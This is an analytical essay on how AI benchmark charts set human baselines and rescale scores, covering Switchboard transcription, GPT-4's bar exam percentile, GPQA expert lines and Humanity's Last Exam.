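The gap between the first model's score and the human score determines how far each point of improvement moves the line. Suppose people score 90 on two tests. On one, the first model scored 40, so the gap is 50 points and each point moves the line by 2 units. On the other, the first model scored 80, so the gap is 10 points and each point moves the line by 10 units. If models then gain 5 points a year on both tests, the second line is five times as steep as the first and reaches zero in two years instead of ten.

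The chart's most striking feature is the shrinking time between a test's introduction and the moment when models pass people. Faster progress would produce that pattern, but so would introducing tests on which models already score close to humans. Readers can't distinguish these causes from the chart alone, because every line starts at −100 whatever the original gap was. They also need the unscaled first scores.

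Scores above the human line are stretched in the same way. A score of 95 appears at +10 for the first test and at +50 for the second, so a line's height above zero does not show how far machines are ahead of humans.

Test conditions also changed. According to Contextual AI, researchers began testing models with few or no worked examples in the prompt after GPT-3, which made the newer curves slightly less steep. This makes progress appear to accelerate less.

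### The AI Index version

Stanford HAI publishes a similar chart in its annual AI Index, with human performance at 100 per cent. The values fit a simpler calculation, which divides the model's score by the human score. Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, which reproduces data from the 2025 edition, gives an example. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text and pictures, the best model scored 59.4 per cent at the end of 2023 and 78.2 per cent in 2024, while the human figure was 82.6. The model scores are therefore 72 and 95 per cent of the human score. With the 2023 result as the first score, the Kiela formula gives −100 and −19.

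The AI Index method shows where each test began. In MUFG's *AI Performance vs. Humans* (2025), a bank's copy of the chart, competition-level mathematics started at 8 per cent of the human score and English language understanding at 94 per cent. On the Kiela scale, both would start at −100. English language understanding then rose to 102 per cent, a small gain on the AI Index chart. The Kiela scale would show the same gain as a rise from −100 to +33.

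Dividing by the human score has its own drawbacks. On a test with four answers to each question, a model that guesses at random will score about 25 out of 100. If humans score 90, that is 28 per cent of human performance. The method also makes differences near the top look small. The last ImageNet winner made less than half as many errors as the human annotator, but its accuracy of 97.75 per cent was only 103 per cent of the annotator's 94.9 per cent.

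The data in the 2025 edition end in 2024. The chart in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) covers 2012 to 2025 and adds OSWorld, a test in which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer. The best AI result in 2025 was 66.3 per cent, about 92 per cent of the human score of 72.35 per cent.

### Two human error rates for the same telephone calls

Both versions reduce a study of human performance to a single number. The ImageNet line comes from one trained annotator. For Switchboard, two companies tested people on the same recordings within a few months and got different results.

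The Switchboard test consists of telephone conversations between strangers about a set topic. Its metric is word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. For years, researchers quoted a human rate of 4 per cent. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no data behind it.

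Microsoft sent work to a commercial transcription company every week, and one week Xiong's team at Microsoft included the test recordings without saying why. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. Their error rate was 5.9 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for Microsoft's system. The test has about 21,400 words, so the difference was roughly 20 words. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) later reported that the two rates were not statistically different.

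IBM's researchers doubted the human figure and commissioned their own study, described in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three transcribers with good records on past projects worked independently, and a senior colleague checked each transcript. The transcribers knew the conventions of the official answer key. After the check, their error rates were 5.6, 5.1 and 5.2 per cent. IBM took the lowest, 5.1 per cent, as the human level and concluded that its own system, at 5.5 per cent, had not reached it.

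The next table shows how much this choice matters. Saon and colleagues give successive machine error rates of 14, 8.0, 6.6 and 5.8 per cent. The table adds IBM's 5.5 per cent and the 5.1 per cent that Microsoft reached later in 2017. It uses 14 per cent as an example of a first score and reverses the sign because lower error is better.

| Human error rate | 14% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
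|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (Microsoft) | −100 | −26 | −9 | +1 | +5 | +10 |
| 5.1% (IBM) | −100 | −33 | −17 | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| 4% (older figure) | −100 | −40 | −26 | −18 | −15 | −11 |

Machines passed Microsoft's figure for human performance in 2016 and matched IBM's in 2017. They had still not matched the older figure by 2022, when the best published result under the usual scoring was 4.3 per cent.

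Microsoft wanted to measure the error rate of professionals doing routine work, while IBM wanted something closer to the best that people can do. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), both from Microsoft, estimate that IBM's procedure involved 12 to 18 rounds of listening, and add that IBM chose its best transcriber based on scores on the test itself. Using more transcribers, or letting them confer, would probably have lowered the error rate further. Stolcke and Droppo ask how much human effort a study should allow, which can't be settled by any fact about the recordings.

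The two studies' human error rates differed much more on CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3 per cent, while IBM's best transcriber had 6.8 per cent. One likely reason is that IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard short, separate clips. IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3 per cent, better than Microsoft's transcribers but much worse than IBM's best. The chart's "speech recognition" line does not include these harder calls.

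IBM's team also suspected that Switchboard favoured machines, because 36 of the 40 speakers in the test appear in the usual training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked this with Microsoft's system, which had an average error of 7.5 per cent on the four new speakers and 5.9 per cent on the rest. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, showed almost the same difference, with 7.7 per cent and 6.0 per cent. The four new speakers were probably just harder to understand, though four are too few to rule out a small advantage for the machine.

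Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, later had a linguist correct errors in the answer key. Most of the changes concerned contractions. The old key had expanded every "I'm" into "I am", so a single mistake could count as two. With the new key and fairer rules for sounds such as "uh-huh", the error rate of IBM's latest system fell from 4.3 to 2.3 per cent.

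The researchers also bought transcripts from human services. Two that labelled the speakers had error rates of 4.3 and 4.8 per cent. Two that did not had rates of about 12 and 13 per cent, partly because people tend to leave out words that carry little meaning. The researchers also had to score these two against a rougher version of the key. While correcting the key, the linguist could consult the human transcripts but not the machine ones, which if anything favoured the humans. IBM's system still made about half as many errors as the best service. By 2022 there was good evidence that a machine could beat commercial transcribers on these calls. The evidence for 2016 was much weaker, but a chart can make machines passing humans in that year look just as definite.

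### A plateau behind a steep line

The scale can also hide a slowdown. Suppose people score 90 on a test and the best models score 40, 80, 82, 83 and 84 in five successive years. The formula gives −100, −20, −16, −14 and −12. The line rises by an average of 22 units a year over the whole period, but by an average of less than 3 a year after the second year.

At the overall average pace, models would reach the human score in about six months, but at the more recent pace they would take four and a half years. The plateau would be easy to miss on a chart that covers 25 years, with a dozen lines crowded together just below zero.

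A different starting point would make the same plateau look like steady progress. If the paper that introduced the test had reported the model that scored 80 instead of the one that scored 40, the last four values would be −100, −80, −70 and −60. The line would then climb 40 units in three years instead of 8, even though the models' test scores would be the same.

The opposite mistake is to treat every flat stretch as a slowdown in ability. A second test might have the same human score, with models scoring 40, 94, 96, 97 and 98. After the second year, the lines for both tests rise by the same amounts.

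| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test: score | 40 | 80 | 82 | 83 | 84 |
| First test: rescaled | −100 | −20 | −16 | −14 | −12 |
| First test: error rate | 60% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 16% |
| First test: log-odds | −0.41 | 1.39 | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.66 |
| Second test: score | 40 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| Second test: rescaled | −100 | +8 | +12 | +14 | +16 |
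| Second test: error rate | 60% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Second test: log-odds | −0.41 | 2.75 | 3.18 | 3.48 | 3.89 |

On the first test, models' errors fell by only a fifth in the last three years, and their log-odds rose by 0.27. This slowdown is visible however the results are plotted. On the second test, errors fell by two-thirds and log-odds rose by 1.14. The second set of gains is much more useful to someone who has to correct the models' mistakes, although both would appear as the same nearly flat line on the chart.

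A poor answer key also distorts error rates and log-odds, as it did for ImageNet. When Faria and colleagues corrected Switchboard's answer key and scoring rules, nearly half of the errors counted against IBM's system under the usual scoring disappeared.

Estimates of invalid questions also need care. Stanford HAI's 2026 summary gives an invalid-question rate of 42 per cent for GSM8K, one of the twelve tests on the chart, but its graph labels the figure as precision among 50 questions. That would normally mean that 21 of the 50 questions a detection method found most suspicious were invalid. The rate for the whole test is presumably much lower, so readers should not treat 58 per cent as the ceiling for scores.

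### How tests enter and leave the chart

Kiela and colleagues chose popular benchmarks for the first chart, and the 2023 update added well-known tests of language models. To become popular, a test usually has to be hard for the models of its time, but not so hard that they make no progress. If the first models had already matched people, researchers would have had little reason to adopt it. BIG-Bench Hard began with tasks on which models had done worse than people, so its line had to start below zero. (Humanity's Last Exam, the subject of a later section, applied a similar filter to single questions.)

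Tests also drop out of the charts. For its 2023 AI Index, Stanford HAI analysed about 50 benchmarks and included just over 20. Vanessa Parli, who worked on the report, said the team left some out because most had shown so little progress that year. It is reasonable to omit tests that no longer separate models, but if the flat lines disappear and new, harder tests replace them, most of the remaining lines will be rising steeply. Suppose one test has levelled off at +10 and another is rising by 50 units a year. Their average rise is 25 units a year, and removing the first test increases it to 50 without any change in the models.

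A larger collection gives an idea of what a chart of favourites leaves out. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied 3,765 benchmarks for images and language, using results up to the middle of 2021. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The team then looked for curves with at least five record scores over at least a year and found 1,079 of them, from 654 benchmarks. Some benchmarks had several curves because researchers had scored them with several metrics. A clustering program sorted the curves by shape:

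| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little or no improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Little improvement, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

Steady growth was the most common shape, but most curves had a long flat stretch at one end or the other. Ott and colleagues note that a flat ending can reflect a real slowdown, a ceiling, or researchers losing interest and no longer submitting results. A frontier line looks the same in each case. The team also found no clear pattern in when progress on a given task would speed up or stall, which is a reason to be cautious about extending any single line.

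These shares describe only the more successful benchmarks, since more than four-fifths of the collection had too few record results to give a curve. The data came from Papers With Code, a public website that depended on people entering results. After checking a sample of papers, the team estimated that the site held only about a third of all record scores, so some apparent plateaus may be gaps in the records. Attention was also very uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22 per cent appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

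The newest large study of saturation, by Akhtar and colleagues, does not use a human line because they consider human baselines too often missing or inconsistently measured. They began with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports from major AI developers, and generally kept those that had current leaderboards and appeared in at least five reports. They then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. As a result, the sample mostly leaves out tests that companies tried once and dropped.

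They found high saturation in 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 per cent of those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Benchmarks with secret test questions were no less saturated than the others, though only four of the 60 kept their questions secret. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index itself depends on the number of questions. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by crowd workers, but the crowd workers' tests were older on average, and the data could not fully separate the effects of age and authorship.

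The figure for the youngest group is the most relevant to the original chart. If over 40 per cent of widely used tests stop separating the best models within two years, Kiela and colleagues were right that tests quickly stop being useful. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this can be good news if models have mastered the task.

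## Bar exam percentiles and expert scores on GPQA

Claims that a model performs at expert level depend on which experts it is compared with. Machines passed human transcribers in either 2016 or 2017, for example, depending on which company had hired the transcribers. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which most US states require new lawyers to pass. In September 2024, it announced that a later model, o1, had outscored scientists with PhDs on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

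### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

A percentile gives the share of a comparison group that scored lower. If 62 per cent of the group scored below 298, a score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile. The same score has a higher percentile in a weaker group.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charts the percentiles of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on academic and professional exams. One of the largest gains was on the Uniform Bar Exam. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put near the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, near the 10th. On the LSAT, the law school entrance test, GPT-4 was near the 88th percentile and GPT-3.5 near the 40th. On the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school, both were near the 54th.

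The bar exam result came from a 2024 study by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* reports a total score of 297 for GPT-4. Passing scores range from 260 to 273, depending on the state. The exam takes 12 hours over two days. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essay questions and two longer exercises in which candidates write legal documents using the materials provided.

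The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) found no source for OpenAI's percentile in the technical report. An early draft of the Katz study mentioned a percentile chart in a footnote. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart was for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

That chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeaters and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score in the Illinois charts is about 264 for February and 282 for July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups:

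| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois charts published before the state adopted the Uniform Bar Exam. The state's earlier exam was similar but not identical.

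Martínez had to estimate the other two rows. First-time takers average 143.8 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled that figure and estimated the average for the whole exam at 287.6. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and calculated its width, the standard deviation, from New York's pass mark and pass rate. He used the formula σ = (x − μ)/z, where σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, μ the average, and z the point on a standard bell curve that has the share of people who failed below it. The standard deviation comes to about 35 points, which puts GPT-4's 298 at the 62nd percentile.

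To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed all scores below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31 per cent of first-time takers score below 270 and 62 per cent score below 298. GPT-4 therefore beat (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45 per cent, of those who passed. (The study's abstract says 48, which is its figure for a score of 300.)

These estimates combine a national average with one state's pass rate, so they could easily be off by several points. The 15th percentile for the written half is the least certain. Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on that half, as if they had all failed the exam, but a candidate can make up for weak essays with good multiple-choice answers. He expected the resulting errors in the two halves to cancel out. But if scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.7, his averages and standard deviations would put GPT-4's written score near the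 20th percentile of those who passed, which is still low.

The written score is also uncertain. Two members of Katz's team, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked GPT-4's answers by comparing them with good answers from real candidates. Official graders have detailed guidelines for each question and practise on 30 essays without knowing who wrote them. Katz and colleagues say they marked conservatively and that other lawyers who saw a selection of the answers gave marks at least as high. Martínez calculates that if the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4's writing would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers.

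He also repeated the multiple-choice test, and GPT-4 got 75.6 per cent right, almost the same as the 75.7 per cent found by Katz and colleagues. Changing the test setup made more difference. GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent right with only the instruction "Please answer the following question" and 79.5 per cent with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. Those two scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed.

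A gain of nine percentage points in accuracy can move a model past a third of the group because many people score near the middle. On the full exam, a first-time candidate who goes from 280 to 300 points rises from the 41st to the 64th percentile, while one who goes from 340 to 360 rises only from the 93rd to the 98th. If each model in a series scored 20 points higher than the last, a chart of their percentiles would rise steeply in the middle and flatten at the top.

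Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither point addresses the objection that February candidates are a weaker group. Martínez's July chart is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic.

Despite the dispute, there is little doubt that GPT-4 passed. Its score was 28 points above the most common pass mark, while GPT-3.5's was 57 points below it. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, so by his figures the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is still 60 percentile points.

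In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers, or with those who passed if the aim is to compare it with actual lawyers. Even the second comparison is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would do lawyers' work, because candidates have little professional reason to aim far above the pass mark and the multiple-choice questions do not resemble what lawyers do.

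### The experts and non-experts behind GPQA

David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) so that searching the web would not be enough to answer its questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions, each with four possible answers.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had PhDs in the relevant field, or were studying for one, got 65 per cent of the GPQA questions right, or 74 per cent after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field got only 34 per cent right, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

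Most charts today use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. This filter removes many questions that are faulty or easy to look up, but it also means that the questions were chosen using the human answers.

Suppose every expert has a 90 per cent chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a test and a 40 per cent chance in the other half. Experts will average 65 per cent. Two of them will both be right on 81 per cent of the easier half and 16 per cent of the harder half. If the test's makers keep only those questions, the two experts will have a perfect score on what is left. A third expert, just as good, would average about 82 per cent.

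The rule has the opposite effect on non-experts. Three people guessing at random on four-option questions will average 25 per cent overall, but only about 17 per cent on the questions that at least two of them got wrong. The original validators' scores on Diamond therefore exaggerate the gap between experts and non-experts.

LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results, lists expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3 per cent. The figure would be 100 per cent if both experts had answered every question correctly, so Diamond must include some questions that an expert missed. Presumably the expert accepted the official answer afterwards.

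### A new expert baseline and the latest models

Testing new people avoids this problem. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). They scored just under 70 per cent, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The questions were not selected using these experts' answers, so selection could not inflate their score by favouring questions they had answered correctly by luck. However, the questions were still ones that earlier experts had mostly been able to answer.

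Charts can therefore draw at least four different expert lines:

| Human score | People | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Original experts | Main set |
| 74% | Original experts, discounting clear mistakes | Main set |
| Just under 70% | PhDs recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |
| 81.3% | Original experts | Diamond, chosen partly by their answers |

With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3 per cent on Diamond, above the first three lines and below the fourth. An early version, o1-preview, scored 73.3 per cent, just below the 74 per cent line. OpenAI's own group is the best comparison for either model, because its members answered the same questions and had no part in choosing them.

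The overall score also combines very different results across subjects. o1 got 92.8 per cent in physics, 69.2 per cent in biology and 64.7 per cent in chemistry. If the PhDs scored about 70 per cent in each field, o1 was clearly ahead only in physics. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

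Newer models are well above all four lines. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, updated in autumn 2026, gives the top score as 96.3 per cent, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It compares this with an expert score of 65 per cent, which comes from the main set, not Diamond. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a collection of tests hosted by the UK government, also pairs Diamond with the 65 per cent figure. In 2024, when models were passing the lines one by one, this mix-up could change whether a model appeared to outscore the experts. GPT-6 Astra outscores them either way, but the 65 per cent figure makes its margin look wider than it would against OpenAI's PhDs.

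Diamond can no longer show much further progress. A score of 96.3 per cent means about seven wrong answers, and some of those may be marked wrong only because the answer key has errors. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8 per cent of the questions may be invalid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used models' answers to look for suspicious questions and flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered. On those six, weaker models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on an answer that the key marks wrong. The key could be wrong, or the stronger models could have chosen a wrong option that the question writers made tempting on purpose.

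### What reviews of human baselines found

Similar problems affect many other benchmarks. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines in AI research in 2025, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main faults as small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. The ImageNet line, which comes from one annotator, is an extreme case of the first fault. Comparing models' Diamond scores with people's scores on the main set is an example of the second.

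Testing people and models on different items can make the models look better or worse. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark based on psychology experiments, takes most of its human scores from the original studies' data. In its visual recognition task, the people in the original study saw photographs, while the AI agents see simpler composed images. The paper says people would probably do better on the simpler images too, so the comparison flatters the agents. The benchmark's makers plan to test people on their own version of all ten tasks.

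Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is a matter of opinion. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 117 people to 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as morality, irony and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 per cent of the time. In a task about whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A model can score above the human line on such a test by learning the label writers' opinions, without understanding people better than humans do. Ying and colleagues do not extend this criticism to specialist tests with objectively correct answers.

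Better reporting would expose many of these faults. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks reports to state how many people were in the human baseline, how they were recruited, how long they had and what resources they could use, or to explain why there is no baseline. These details would let readers judge the comparison, but a well-documented group can still be the wrong one for the question.

### Measuring against the world's population

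Romero and colleagues propose a scale based on the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task. If that share is p, the difficulty level is −log(p) in some base B. In base 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a thousand could answer is at level 3. A specialist question could be at level 3 even if most specialists get it right. Unless the scale corrects for lucky guesses, no four-option question could be above about level 0.6.

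Nobody has given such questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers use language models to estimate the results. Each prompt contains a question from a published test, such as an international school assessment or a public reasoning test, along with a description of the people who took it and the share who answered correctly. The model then estimates the share of the whole world that would answer correctly, accounting for differences in age, schooling, language and health.

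The researchers tested the method on cases with known answers by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as younger people or women. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when using the subgroup's own success rate. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The models' TIMSS estimates also correlated less strongly with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup rates did (about 0.83), so the adjustment seems to have made the ranking of questions by difficulty less accurate. This is a serious weakness, because an estimate for the whole world depends on getting differences between countries right.

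The project also found that the steps on an existing set of scales were far from equal. Going up one level divided the estimated share of people who would succeed by about five on the knowledge scale and by about 17 on the attention scale, but barely changed it on the comprehension scale. A model at level 4 on two of these scales could therefore match very different shares of humanity. After recalibrating the scales, Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. This approach would make results from different benchmarks comparable, but the estimates are not yet good enough to replace a line based on real people.

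### A representative sample or the relevant specialists

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes testing models and a large sample of people on ten mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The sample would represent adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (high school in the US). People and models would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each ability, a chart would show the percentage of the sample that the model outperformed.

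A fixed and documented group would prevent the confusion over February and July candidates. Separate results for each ability would also stop strong knowledge from hiding poor memory. But the published charts show only invented systems, and the quality of charts of real systems would depend on tasks that the field still has to build. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in areas such as attention and learning.

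A representative sample also contains few specialists in any one subject. If one adult in a thousand could answer a typical graduate-level physics question, a sample of 2,000 would include about two of them. A model could outperform 99 per cent of the sample on these questions and still do worse than almost every physicist. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability.

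The bar exam shows why this matters for questions about jobs. GPT-3.5 failed the exam by 57 points, but it would probably have scored near the top of a representative sample of adults, because few adults have studied law. An employer or client wants to know how a system compares with the people who would otherwise do the work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that where readers would expect a human baseline, they cannot fully interpret a claim about a model's ability without professionals' results on the same task.

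For questions about jobs, the specialist line is the better choice. A representative sample suits broader claims, such as that a system has the mental abilities of a typical adult. For a specialist line, the tasks must also come from the job, and the specialists should have their usual tools and enough time. GPQA's experts provide a good standard for answering difficult science questions, but not for running a laboratory. METR's time horizon, which a later section explains, instead uses the time skilled people take to complete tasks. Burnell and colleagues also say that anyone deploying a system for a particular use must test it on the actual work.

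Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that even a good specialist line compares a machine working alone with a person working alone. Because people in many jobs will use AI as they work, Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure what people and AI achieve together. The studies they cite have mixed results. In one, people and AI together assessed research evidence more accurately than either did alone. In another, adding an AI teammate often made coordination and trust worse. They would keep solo tests as a cheap first check and save tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment.

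## Humanity's Last Exam, a test built from questions that models failed

GPQA used people's answers to choose the questions for its Diamond subset. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used AI models' answers instead, keeping questions that the leading models of 2024 got wrong. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the exam in January 2025. At that time, the best of the models used to filter the questions scored 8 per cent. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with access to tools such as web search.

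### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came from nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author of the paper.

A contributor first had to try each question on several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model failed it. On multiple-choice questions one model could be right, in case it had guessed. The version that appeared in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the number left at each stage:

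| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to write a question that models fail | More than 70,000 |
| Questions that passed the model check | About 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 |
| Final public set | 2,500 |

The exam launched with 3,000 questions, and the organisers later removed some that had errors or that a web search could easily answer. About 41 per cent of the final questions are in mathematics. Others ask for the translation of an inscription on a Roman tombstone, or for the number of tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers also keep a private set of questions.

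In about four-fifths of the 70,000 attempts, the models did too well for the question to pass the filter. Some attempts were probably reworked versions of the same question, so this fraction is only a rough guide, but models could evidently answer a large share of the questions experts first thought of. The models' first scores would have been much higher on the unfiltered questions.

### What the filter did to the first scores

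Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly 30 per cent of the time. It tries every question once, and the test's makers keep the 700 or so that it gets wrong, so its score on those is 0 per cent. On a second try it will get about 210 of the 700 right, which is 30 per cent again. A chart that started with the first try would show a steep rise, even though the model had not changed.

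The size of this rebound depends on how much luck affects the model's answers. If the model always gets the same 300 questions right and all the others wrong, it will score 0 per cent on the second try too.

The organisers ran the filter models again on the finished exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6 and o1 8.0. Some of these correct answers could be guesses. Multiple-choice questions, each with at least five options, make up 24 per cent of the exam, so a model that guessed at random on all of them and failed everything else would score up to 4.8 per cent on average. The *Nature* paper therefore warns against treating small changes near zero as progress.

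The rebound was therefore at most about 8 points, and it does not inflate the later rise, because the published record starts with these second tries. The filter could still have helped newer models. A model no better than o1 that made different mistakes would score higher, since the organisers had not removed the questions it could answer. There is little sign of this. Neither Grok 2 nor DeepSeek R1 was part of the filter, and Grok 2 scored 3.0 per cent, while R1 scored 8.5 per cent on the text-only questions. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 13.4 per cent on the text-only questions, and some of its lead over o1 may come from the filter. Selection explains the low start and perhaps a few points of the early rise, but not most of the climb to 74 per cent.

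The filter also affects the paper's measure of overconfidence. The organisers asked models to state their confidence in each answer, and most models were badly overconfident. But questions chosen because models failed them will include many that models answered confidently and wrongly, so the exam probably makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions.

### Scores with and without tools

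The first four rows of the next table come from the *Nature* paper. The next four come from R&D World (2026), which collected them from the companies' own documents, and the last three come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | – |
| o1 | 8.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | – |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
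| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% |

Tools added between 5.5 and 10.8 points for the four models tested both with and without them. A line from o1's 8.0 per cent without tools to Fable 5.2's 74.2 per cent with them therefore reflects both better models and the addition of tools. If tools helped Fable 5.2 about as much as they helped the other four, it would score between 63 and 69 per cent without them. That would still be a rise of at least 55 points in under two years.

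The column without tools is better for judging the shape of the curve. In log-odds, progress was fast and roughly steady, with a gain of about 1.4 in the eight months from o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) and about the same in the ten months from GPT-5 to Mythos 5 (June 2026). In percentage points, progress looks like it accelerated markedly, because the score rose by 17 points in the first period and 34 in the second.

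Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) put the leading score at 44.7 per cent at the start of April 2026, for Google's Gemini 3.1, and guessed that models might begin to saturate the exam in a year or two.

In a web summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, "with tools" covers web search, page retrieval and running code, with up to three million tokens of working text. The public questions have been online since early 2025, so a model with web access might find the answers. Anthropic blocked sites that discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts for signs of copying, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. These checks cannot catch answers that a model absorbed in training. The private set is meant to detect that problem, because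 a model that had memorised the public answers would do noticeably worse on the private questions.

Safety restrictions can also change a score. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. In an independent test described in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the earlier Fable 5 refused 9 per cent of the exam's questions and scored 53 per cent. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it got 58 per cent of the remaining questions right, close to Mythos 5's 59.0 per cent without tools. Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, so a weaker model may have answered some of the biology questions in its place.

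### Wrong answers in the key

A question passes the filter if the models' answers differ from the contributor's. That happens when the question is hard, but also when the contributor is wrong.

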